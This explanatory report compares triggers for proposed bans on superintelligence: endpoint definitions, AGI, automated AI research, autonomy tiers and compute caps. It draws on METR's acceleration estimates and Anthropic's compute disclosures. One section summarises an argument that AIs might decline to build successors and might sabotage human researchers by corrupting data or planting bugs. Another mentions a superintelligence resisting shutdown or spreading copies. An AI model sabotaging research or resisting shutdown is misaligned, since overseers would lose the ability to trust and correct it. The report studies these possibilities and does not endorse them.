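# Earlier triggers and political support in proposals to ban superintelligence

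## What is a trigger, and what is the dispute about?

Superintelligence is AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It remains hypothetical, but leading AI companies aim to build it, and since 2025 scientists, campaigners and members of the US Congress have proposed laws and treaties to forbid it. The proposals differ on when the prohibition should begin. Some would forbid only superintelligence itself. Others would start the prohibition earlier, for instance when AI can do the work of AI researchers, or whenever training a model takes more than a fixed amount of computation.

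A ban's trigger is the condition that makes its prohibitions apply. In March 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a week earlier. "More powerful than GPT-4" was the trigger, and it would have applied to the next generation of models immediately. A ban with an endpoint trigger applies only once superintelligence is reached, while one with an earlier trigger applies at some ability, design feature or amount of computation that comes before it.

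A ban with a late trigger may take effect only after superintelligence has been built. An earlier trigger restricts AI that people already use and pay for, so the ban may lose their support.

### The basic terms

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, describes the minimum that would qualify as superintelligence. He asks readers to picture a great many AI systems, each more able than the best human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating closely. He compares dealing with such a thing to negotiating with a more advanced civilisation. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can do nothing else.

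The US government now uses almost the same word for something else. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order borrows the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. That definition includes spam filters, which nobody who proposes to ban superintelligence has in mind.

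Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks. For example, it could do most jobs that people do by computer or phone about as well as a competent employee. Definitions vary. Aguirre sets "full" AGI at the level of top experts in essentially every field, which no single human reaches, and mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI by whether it earned OpenAI $100 billion. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might already qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). So a ban that starts at AGI could apply today or be years from taking effect, depending on which definition the law adopts.

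An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting with little supervision. OpenAI's Deep Research, for example, takes a user's question, searches the web and works through what it finds. A chatbot that gives advice and leaves the user to act on it is more passive. Agents were slow to arrive partly because errors accumulate over many steps. Aguirre calculates that a system must get each step right about 97% of the time to finish a 20-step task half the time.

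Automated AI research is the use of AI to design, build and test better AI. It can be partial, as when a model writes training data for its successor. A fully automated system would propose a change to the training method, write the code, run the experiment and choose what to try next, with no researcher directing it. Automated AI research is the most discussed precursor capability, an ability that people expect to lead towards superintelligence. Lawmakers include other abilities in their lists. A September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban a set of "precursor characteristics" that includes the capacity to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

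Full automation could allow recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same, with little human input. For example, one model might design a successor that is better at research, and that successor might design the next in half the time. Aguirre sees RSI as the last stage of a feedback loop already under way. In the earlier stages, success in AI attracts investment in chips and data centres, which takes years to pay off, and human-led research with AI help produces new models every year or two. AI-written training data brings gains within months, and AI systems that build their own tools could bring them within days or weeks. In March 2025, Aguirre listed the final, autonomous stage as not yet possible and its speed as unknown.

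Recursive self-improvement (RSI) and superintelligence are different, and a ban could name either. Giella quotes recent remarks in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned about them separately. He found it hard to imagine humans keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", and equally hard to imagine them keeping control over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people.

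### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for an endpoint ban is the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 and since signed by tens of thousands of people. The signatories want a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

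The ban would lift only if there were both a scientific consensus and public buy-in. It has no end date, and the text doesn't specify who would judge whether a consensus exists or how to measure buy-in. The ban is therefore indefinite but not permanent, whereas Sanders has called for a permanent one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, denies that it is a ban "in the usual sense" and presents the call as a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in the organisers' press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). That is a fair account of the motive, but a prohibition that lasts until someone meets a safety standard is still a prohibition in law.

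In a short preamble, the organisers describe the target as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Each part of this description sets a high bar, so a system that beat every living scientist at research but was only average at persuasion or military strategy would not meet it. In the press release, Hardin drops "significantly" and writes "most cognitive tasks", which sets a noticeably lower bar.

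Other advocates define superintelligence differently. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, uses the word for systems that are fully autonomous and able to overpower a country's security forces. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, sets a much lower threshold. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is close to what most people call AGI. Two politicians who both promise to ban superintelligence could therefore mean laws that would take effect years apart.

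### The possible triggers, from latest to earliest

| Trigger | What the ban would forbid | What would stay legal |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Building AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially everything | Everything short of that, including AGI and AI that does AI research |
| AGI | Building AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks | Specialised AI, and general assistants with serious gaps |
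| Full automation of AI research | Building AI that can develop better AI without human direction | Coding assistants and other tools that human researchers direct |
| Highly autonomous general agents | Building AI that combines independence, breadth and high skill | Chatbots, closely supervised assistants, and specialised agents such as self-driving cars |
| A compute cap (a legal limit on the arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model) | Training or running a model above the limit | Any model below the limit, whatever it can do |
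| Today's frontier models | Training anything more capable than the best current systems | Using the models already on the market, and building specialised AI |

The order is approximate. AI might learn to do AI research before it matches people at most other work, in which case the second and third rows would change places. A compute cap could go almost anywhere in the order, because its effect depends on where it is set. A cap far above current practice would restrict nobody at first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a limit slightly below the computation used to train some models already in public use. Companies could keep offering those models but could not train new ones on that scale. A fixed cap also permits more capable systems over time, because better algorithms reduce the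 number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability each year.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, also show why a ban's trigger can differ from the danger it is meant to prevent. To prevent superintelligence, they want to halt progress before anyone creates AGI that could automate AI research, because they think superintelligence might follow quickly. Inspectors cannot measure how close a half-trained model is to automating research, but they can count chips and estimate operations. Scher and colleagues therefore base the rule on operations, and add limits on research to stop developers getting round it with better algorithms. Because the rule relies on what inspectors can check, it forbids some harmless models along with the dangerous ones. They would exempt safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

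### What counts as "development"

The word "development" shifts the trigger too. It can mean producing a finished superintelligence, or it can mean any effort to produce one.

If the ban applies only to a finished superintelligence, the Statement affects no system on the market today. It also prevents very little, because a developer breaks the rule only once it has built one. If the ban also applies to efforts to build one, it may already cover entire companies. Miotti quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing the firm as "a superintelligence research company" before anything else.

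Most supporters probably mean something in between. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who signed the Statement, describes one version in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Under this version, nobody should take an action that has a substantial chance of being the "proximate cause" of superintelligence, but ordinary AI work could continue. Mowshowitz points out that the Statement's loudest critics think superintelligence is years away, so by their own estimate a sensible version of the ban would barely affect AI development for the next few years.

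Dean Ball, a policy writer and one of those critics, still objected to the requirement that safety come first. In the exchange that Mowshowitz recounts, Ball could not see "how existing research could really proceed" under it. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, answered that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to implement. Tegmark's analogy is a good defence of a one-sentence statement but a weaker defence of a statute. Lawmakers had to choose an age before any employer could break a child labour law, and choosing a trigger is the equivalent step for a ban on superintelligence.

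Under the "proximate cause" reading, the trigger also changes with expert opinion. If most researchers came to believe that a fully automated AI laboratory would produce superintelligence within months, setting up that laboratory would carry a substantial chance of being the proximate cause. The ban on superintelligence would then become, in practice, a ban on automating AI research. Someone who signed in 2025 believing that the ban would not affect ordinary AI might not have expected this.

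### Two claims, not one

Two claims about the choice of trigger need separate tests, though people often present them as a single dilemma. The first is that a ban that would work cannot pass. The second is that a ban that could pass would not work.

One objection to an endpoint trigger is that it acts too late. Scher and colleagues think AI that automates AI research could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, and they point out that nobody can reliably predict when a system will acquire a dangerous ability. Once such a system exists, a government has to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another. Passing a ban early doesn't answer this objection, because the ban can still have a late trigger. Miotti also thinks time is short, because cheaper and more efficient computing may soon make secret projects impossible to detect, but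 concludes that governments should hurry to adopt a ban on superintelligence itself.

The other claim is that an earlier trigger loses support. Mowshowitz, for example, declined to sign the 2023 letter, which would have stopped the next generation of models, and later signed the 2025 Statement, which would not have stopped it. But Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, signed both, and so did Russell. How a few well-known people chose cannot show how an earlier trigger would affect an alliance of millions of voters or a majority in Congress.

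The two claims need different evidence. Whether an endpoint ban comes too late depends on how fast AI can improve itself and on what regulators can detect. Whether an earlier trigger loses support has to be judged from polls, votes and the behaviour of organised groups. Either claim could be true without the other. If an endpoint ban is too late but support would hold up, campaigners have little reason to ask for anything but an earlier trigger. If support would collapse but an endpoint ban would still be in time, they can leave today's AI alone and lose nothing. If both claims are false, the choice hardly matters for safety or for votes, and campaigners can decide on cost. They face a dilemma only if both claims are true, and its severity would still depend on how late a ban can come, and how much support it can lose, and still succeed.

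## Would a ban that starts at superintelligence come too late?

The argument that a ban starting at superintelligence would come too late begins with the automation of AI research, which could shorten the wait for each new generation of models. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, cites economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. The time between the most capable system that a ban allows and the first one that it forbids would then shrink too. The ban would come too late if that time became shorter than a government needs to detect the danger, decide what to do and enforce its decision.

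In this example with invented numbers, a company trains a model that can do the whole job of an AI researcher, which an endpoint ban permits. Inspectors need two months to find out what the model can do, and regulators need another four to order the company to stop and make it comply. If superintelligence is 12 months away, the order takes effect six months before the company would build it. If superintelligence is three months away, the company builds it one month after the inspectors finish and three months before the order takes effect.

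The example assumes that regulators can order a stop before anyone has broken the rule, which favors the ban. If they can act only against a finished superintelligence, the six months start once it exists, and the ban would come too late however long the gap is.

### Rules that depend on the outcome

Katalina Hernández, a lawyer who has worked for multinational technology companies, makes a legal version of the argument in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025). Hernández objects to proposals that define the banned AI as any that could lead to human extinction. Such a rule cannot apply until the harm has happened, and after human extinction nobody would be left to enforce it.

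Hernández wants lawmakers to forbid precursor capabilities instead, with thresholds as exact as those in nuclear arms control: 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that carries 500 kg over 300 km. Inspectors and export officials use those figures as guides, not as legal limits on ownership, but the figures give them something to measure before anyone has a bomb.

The argument only partly fits a ban on superintelligence, because superintelligence is a level of ability, not an outcome, and someone could in principle test for it before it did any harm. Hernández also conceded in the comments that the original complaint was too broad, since some proposals already rely on limits on chips or computation. The argument applies more strongly if nobody can control the first superintelligence, because the harm would then come almost as soon as it was built.

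Some readers replied that vague prohibitions can still deter. One of them, a lawyer in Tokyo who writes as Harold, pointed to Japan's tax authority, which keeps the limits of its rules ambiguous and decides for itself when a company has violated the spirit of the law. The authority publishes guidance, but a company that exploits a loophole in bad faith cannot rely on that guidance. Another reader wanted the United States and China to list forbidden activities, forbid any unlisted route to superintelligence too, and threaten violators with a joint military strike. Hernández answered that companies would move their most dangerous projects to countries with looser rules, and that their lawyers would look for gaps in whatever text governments signed.

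A vague ban would probably deter cautious companies early, because a nervous board will stay well short of a limit it can't locate. A tax authority can collect what it is owed years later, with penalties, but the threat of later punishment means less to a developer that expects to be beyond punishment if it succeeds, or that believes a rival is about to build superintelligence first.

### How far companies have automated AI research

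The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR access to internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and AI use. METR spent 11 weeks on the work with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

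On METR's main measure, an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

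The estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other ways of analysing the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, while real research is messier.

The length of the gap depends most on bottlenecks, the parts of the work that AI cannot speed up and that hold back the rest. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot check METR's finding.

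Much faster coding can lead to a much smaller gain in research speed, because other work becomes the bottleneck. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic said in June 2026 that its engineers were shipping around eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. In July, Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, examined how much extra research that might produce. If every project takes equal amounts of coding and thinking, a researcher whose coding became instantaneous could finish at most twice as many projects. Kwa guessed that research as a whole would double in speed once each researcher became about 3.5 times as productive, perhaps within a year or so. Some of his colleagues disagreed with the analysis. By November, METR already estimated that the speedup at Anthropic was about twofold.

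In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, which is a good reason for caution. If the figure is roughly right, Anthropic doubled its pace while people still led most of the research. Even a ban that began at full automation might therefore miss much of the acceleration.

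Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Scores on its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed one model's unusually high score to more computation and organisational investment.

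Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, sounded less cautious in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). He meant AI that helps to build its successors, which people can still direct, so his remark does not strictly contradict the October figures, but it does make them a weaker reason to expect the pace to stay level.

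### How long the gap might be

METR's report led some forecasters to change their minds abruptly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, a group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is close to superintelligence, so if both forecasts came true, the gap between the two milestones would be a year at most.

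Their estimates for when the superhuman researcher will arrive range from February 2027 to mid-2028. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's automation figures give late 2027, and employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up give mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

These results are less independent than they look. The authors name the METR report as their biggest single source, and some of the other inputs are Anthropic's own figures. The authors also published in a hurry and warn of possible modelling errors. Three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had barely changed their forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November. In February, METR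 had published a simple model by Kwa that predicted 99% automation of AI research around 2032. Because these forecasts have changed so quickly, they should have wide error bars.

*AI 2027* predicted that AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the path would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, but calls this extrapolation naive. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

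METR's range is wide enough to change the outcome of the example. Suppose the research between the legal model and superintelligence would have taken 12 months at the old pace, and the government still needs six months to respond.

| Pace of research | Length of the gap | When the order takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 12 months | 6 months before superintelligence |
| 1.3 times as fast | About 9 months | About 3 months before |
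| Twice as fast | 6 months | Just as superintelligence arrives |
| 3 times as fast | 4 months | 2 months after |

The table assumes a constant pace. If research keeps accelerating across the gap, every row below the first gets worse.

### How long detection takes

Detection may take longer than two months. Anthropic's safety policy has an if-then rule triggered by "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra summarises it, the rule applies when the company's capabilities advance twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated AI research is a plausible cause of the speedup.

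In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version of Anthropic's report was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

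In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published that view on 5 November, 16 weeks later. That week, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra thought it already had. So nearly four months was not enough to settle the matter, even with a cooperative company and outside experts examining its data.

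A regulator who saw only public products would have had less evidence to act on. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only released models could still have argued that the rate of progress had not changed, and that results from unreleased models made that argument untenable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Detection could therefore be slowing down while the gap closes.

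### Could a ban on attempts act in time?

If a ban also covered attempts to build superintelligence, as the law on murder covers attempted murder, regulators could step in before anyone succeeded. A company that had announced superintelligence as its goal would struggle to deny the attempt.

An attempt to build superintelligence would be hard to prove. People who attempt murder usually do things that innocent people do not, but a company working towards superintelligence uses much the same chips, data and methods as one building a better coding assistant, and it can easily stop advertising its ambitions. Without an admission, a court would need some other sign of how close the company had come, such as the size of its training runs or the share of its research that AI leads. A law that names such signs, as Sanders and Casar's bill does with its list of precursor characteristics, has an earlier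 trigger, even if its title mentions only superintelligence. Banning attempts is a good answer to the argument that the ban would come too late, but it gives up much of what distinguishes a ban that starts at superintelligence from one that starts earlier.

### What if progress stays gradual?

The gap might also stay long. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American in June that AI-written code showed that the technology is helpful but did not amount to "a great leap". He expects progress to continue, though it may or may not speed up.

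This view has some support. Epoch AI, a research group, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, but linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Such an invention can speed up progress without starting a feedback loop. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If such causes explain most of the change, progress could stop accelerating.

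If research moved at a steady pace, regulators would have more chances to test models and correct their own mistakes, but a ban that starts at superintelligence could still come too late. In the table above, research at a constant double speed uses up the entire margin without any runaway growth.

### What if AIs choose not to improve themselves?

Accounts of recursive self-improvement often describe an AI upgrading itself because greater ability would help with almost any goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that most AIs able to do this would have strong reasons not to. A more capable successor might have different goals, and would then threaten the AI that built it much as superintelligence might threaten people.

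Giving the successor the same training objective would not remove the danger, because AIs often learn goals that differ from the ones their training rewards. Salib describes a system that researchers rewarded for opening chests with keys. When they gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key, although it needed only half of them.

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, then considers the order in which AIs are likely to gain the relevant abilities. Understanding the risk from a successor seems easiest, since most people can follow the argument. Improving on the best existing AI is harder, and making the improved system share its builder's goals is harder still. So the first AI able to improve itself would probably understand the risk without knowing how to remove it, and would choose not to do so. Progress would then pause at about human level, at least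 if the AIs could influence it. They might even sabotage human researchers' work by corrupting data or adding bugs to code.

Salib does not discuss triggers for a ban, but if the argument is right, a trigger that applies only when AIs improve themselves on their own initiative would guard against something unlikely. The argument that a ban starting at superintelligence would come too late still holds, because it requires only a company that wants better AI and models that will do the work. At Anthropic, people assign Claude to the research and decide whether to train a successor. Salib allows for much of this, warning that people could improve AI with narrow systems that have no awareness of goals, or build superintelligence directly. Lawmakers who choose a recursive self-improvement (RSI) trigger should word it to cover automated research that a company orders as well as research that an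 AI starts by itself.

### What the lateness claim needs

The claim holds if the gap is shorter than the time the government needs to respond and if a late response is useless. The second condition gets less attention. If officials could shut down a superintelligence a month after its completion, a late order would still be useful. Shutting it down would be far harder if the system could resist, or if copies had already spread to people the government could not reach.

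The evidence does not yet establish how long the gap will be, but it makes a gap of less than a year plausible enough to plan for. Anthropic's disputed threshold suggests that detection alone could take several months of that time. A ban that gives officials no powers until superintelligence exists would therefore probably fail. A ban on superintelligence might still work if inspectors could enter laboratories well beforehand and regulators could halt a project on suspicion. Those powers would have to apply to companies whose systems were still legal, and the shorter the gap, the earlier they would have to begin.

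## Which earlier triggers have researchers proposed?

To halt a project before superintelligence exists, officials need something to measure. Researchers have proposed measuring the computation that goes into a system, the tasks it can do, or properties such as how independently it acts. Most of the detailed proposals combine at least two of these.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre splits AGI into three properties and proposes the strictest regulation for systems that have all three. An autonomous system can carry out multi-step tasks without much human oversight. A general system handles a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for. An intelligent system matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and if it is also general, it matches them across a broad range. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is expert but narrow, while GPT-4 was general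 but neither autonomous nor expert.

A system's tier depends on how many of these properties it has.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Strong in none of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
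| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on risk, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Above a compute cap | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A safety case is a developer's documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level. The leading agents of late 2026 probably belong in RT-3, since they work through long tasks alone and match experts in many fields. Aguirre's tiers would require developers to get permission to train these agents but would not ban them outright. RT-3 works as a ban only while no developer can guarantee that the risk stays below the authorised level.

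The outright prohibition depends on two caps. The first would limit the training of any model to 10²⁷ operations (a 1 followed by 27 zeros), more than any company had used by March 2025. The second would limit any running system, including all the models and software connected to it, to 10²⁰ operations per second. Aguirre roughly estimates that 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running a model perform about 10¹⁸ operations per second, so the running cap equals about 100,000 chips. The running cap would limit how fast an AI system can operate and how many copies can work together, which a cap on training alone would not do.

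Companies would report every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations or run at more than 10¹⁸ per second. Quarterly estimates would be enough at first, but later each output would carry cryptographic proof of the computation behind it. Chip makers would add controls so that a large cluster needed regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. Aguirre wants the United States first to ask companies to stop any run that might exceed the training cap, then to negotiate an agreement with China and other countries. An international agency would check compliance and could lower the cap as algorithms improved.

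Aguirre proposes changing liability law first because regulation is slow. The EU's AI Act, for example, took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even without proof of fault, and executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that the system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it used no more than a tenth of the computation allowed under the cap. Courts could also halt training that clearly endangered the public.

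Aguirre admits that these properties are hard to separate. Greatly increasing one tends to increase the others, and a highly capable adviser may be easy to turn into an agent. The definition of autonomy therefore includes any system that someone could easily make autonomous. This closes a loophole, but it also puts many capable chatbots in the strictest licensed tier.

### A low cap on training

Scher and colleagues would set the cap a thousand times lower. Their draft agreement of November 2025 would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations. A coalition led by the United States and China would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

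They chose such low figures because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and a cap set too high could be disastrous. They also expected algorithms and data to improve before any agreement took effect, which would make a model trained at the cap more capable, perhaps much more so, than one trained at that scale in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Both figures are a few times the cap, but people could keep using these models.

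To enforce the cap, intelligence agencies and police would find existing AI chips through supply-chain records, power use, inspections and whistleblowers. Governments would bring the chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors would check whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

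The agreement also forbids research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Officials would enforce this ban through interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. The ban is much harder to police than the cap, because researchers can develop ideas without a cluster of chips.

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up useful AI and the American lead, and risks exposing secrets to inspectors. They think the halt could last decades. They say the plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but warn that later advances in AI could weaken it.

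### Bans on named abilities

ControlAI prefers to forbid particular abilities. Its plan, *A Narrow Path*, begins with laws and institutions that countries should set up immediately to prevent AI that people cannot control. Aguirre describes the plan as more centralised than his own, *Keep the Future Human*, with all frontier development routed through one international body and flat prohibitions instead of tiers. He endorses it too, but thinks it would take even more political will.

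ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* lists measures that national governments could adopt straight away. The measures would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and its precursors, such as automated AI research and hacking. They would also set up a licensing system and require companies to demonstrate, before running an AI, that it "will not use forbidden capabilities".

Under this last rule, officials don't have to wait for a dangerous ability to appear, because a company that can't show its model meets the rule can't run it. But the rule's scope depends heavily on the word "use". A company might comply with a model that knows how to hack, provided its safeguards reliably stopped the model from hacking. A ban on the ability itself would cover far more models, because a model that can find security flaws to fix them can usually find flaws to exploit, and one that writes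 good software can write the code for training another model.

The demonstration would also be difficult, because a model that fails a test for an ability may still have it. Aguirre hopes for mathematical proofs that a system will stay within limits, but in 2025 such proofs worked only for quite short programs and simple properties. Unless the methods improve a great deal, regulators would have to decide how much evidence short of proof is enough, and a strict standard would turn the rule into a ban on most capable models.

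### Which caps would have stopped the Claude models of 2026?

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), mainly to answer a proposal from OpenAI about how to slow development. Kaplan also gave figures that can be used to test these caps. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he revealed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

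Many of them used much less, but Anthropic has not published exact figures. The table therefore compares a run just below 10²⁶ with one of 5 × 10²⁴, the size of gpt-oss-120B's training run.

| Rule | Threshold | A run just below 10²⁶ | A run of 5 × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's training cap | 10²⁷ | Legal | Legal |
| Aguirre's reporting rule | 10²⁵ | The company must report it | No report needed for training |
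| Scher and colleagues' cap | 10²⁴ | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Aguirre's training cap would have stopped none of these models. Runs below 10²⁶ operations might also have been exempt from strict liability, if regulators had set the exemption threshold at its highest permitted level, a tenth of the cap. Scher and colleagues' cap would almost certainly have stopped all of the models, because it allows only training runs that use fewer than 10²⁴ operations, well below what DeepSeek-R1 needed.

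Aguirre also counts computation more broadly than companies usually do. If a small model learns from a larger model's output, the larger model's training counts too. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic has clarified that its figure includes the later stages of a model's own training, but this leaves open whether the figure also includes the training of any larger model it learned from. Even if the figure excludes that training, a model would need to draw on more than ten runs of this size to reach 10²⁷.

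Aguirre's cap does not count failed trials that people discard, but this exemption does not mention trials that an AI discards. If those counted, a company would use up its allowance faster as AI took over more of its research. The cap would then work partly as a trigger for automated AI research.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" models, so the company's top models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. Nesov guesses about 3 × 10²⁶ for the first Fable 5 and about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a larger model whose training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. If those guesses are right, Aguirre's cap would have allowed every Claude model so far but would stop the larger one.

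### What falling requirements do to a fixed cap

If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a model that takes *N* operations today will take *N*/*rᵗ* in *t* years. It will therefore fit under a cap of *C* operations after log(*N*/*C*)/log(*r*) years.

Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a fixed level of image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations today would fit under a cap of 10²⁶ in two and a half years, and under Scher and colleagues' cap of 10²⁴ in seven and a half. If requirements fell tenfold a year, it would take one year and three years. The lower cap would delay such a model longer, but the abilities possible under it would still grow. At 2.5-fold a year, a model as good as DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025, would have fit under the 10²⁴ cap by about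 mid-2026.

Kaplan goes further and suggests that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account of the post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. If Kaplan is right, companies could reach superintelligence without breaking Aguirre's training cap.

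Aguirre suggests that an international agency could keep lowering the cap. The agency would need to know how fast algorithms were improving, but companies keep their best methods secret. A lower cap would also cover smaller clusters, which are easier to hide. backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computation. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, and that a pause therefore could not last as long. Nesov was less alarmed, estimating that a model as good as the first Fable 5 would take about 10²⁶ operations even with the improved methods of 2026.

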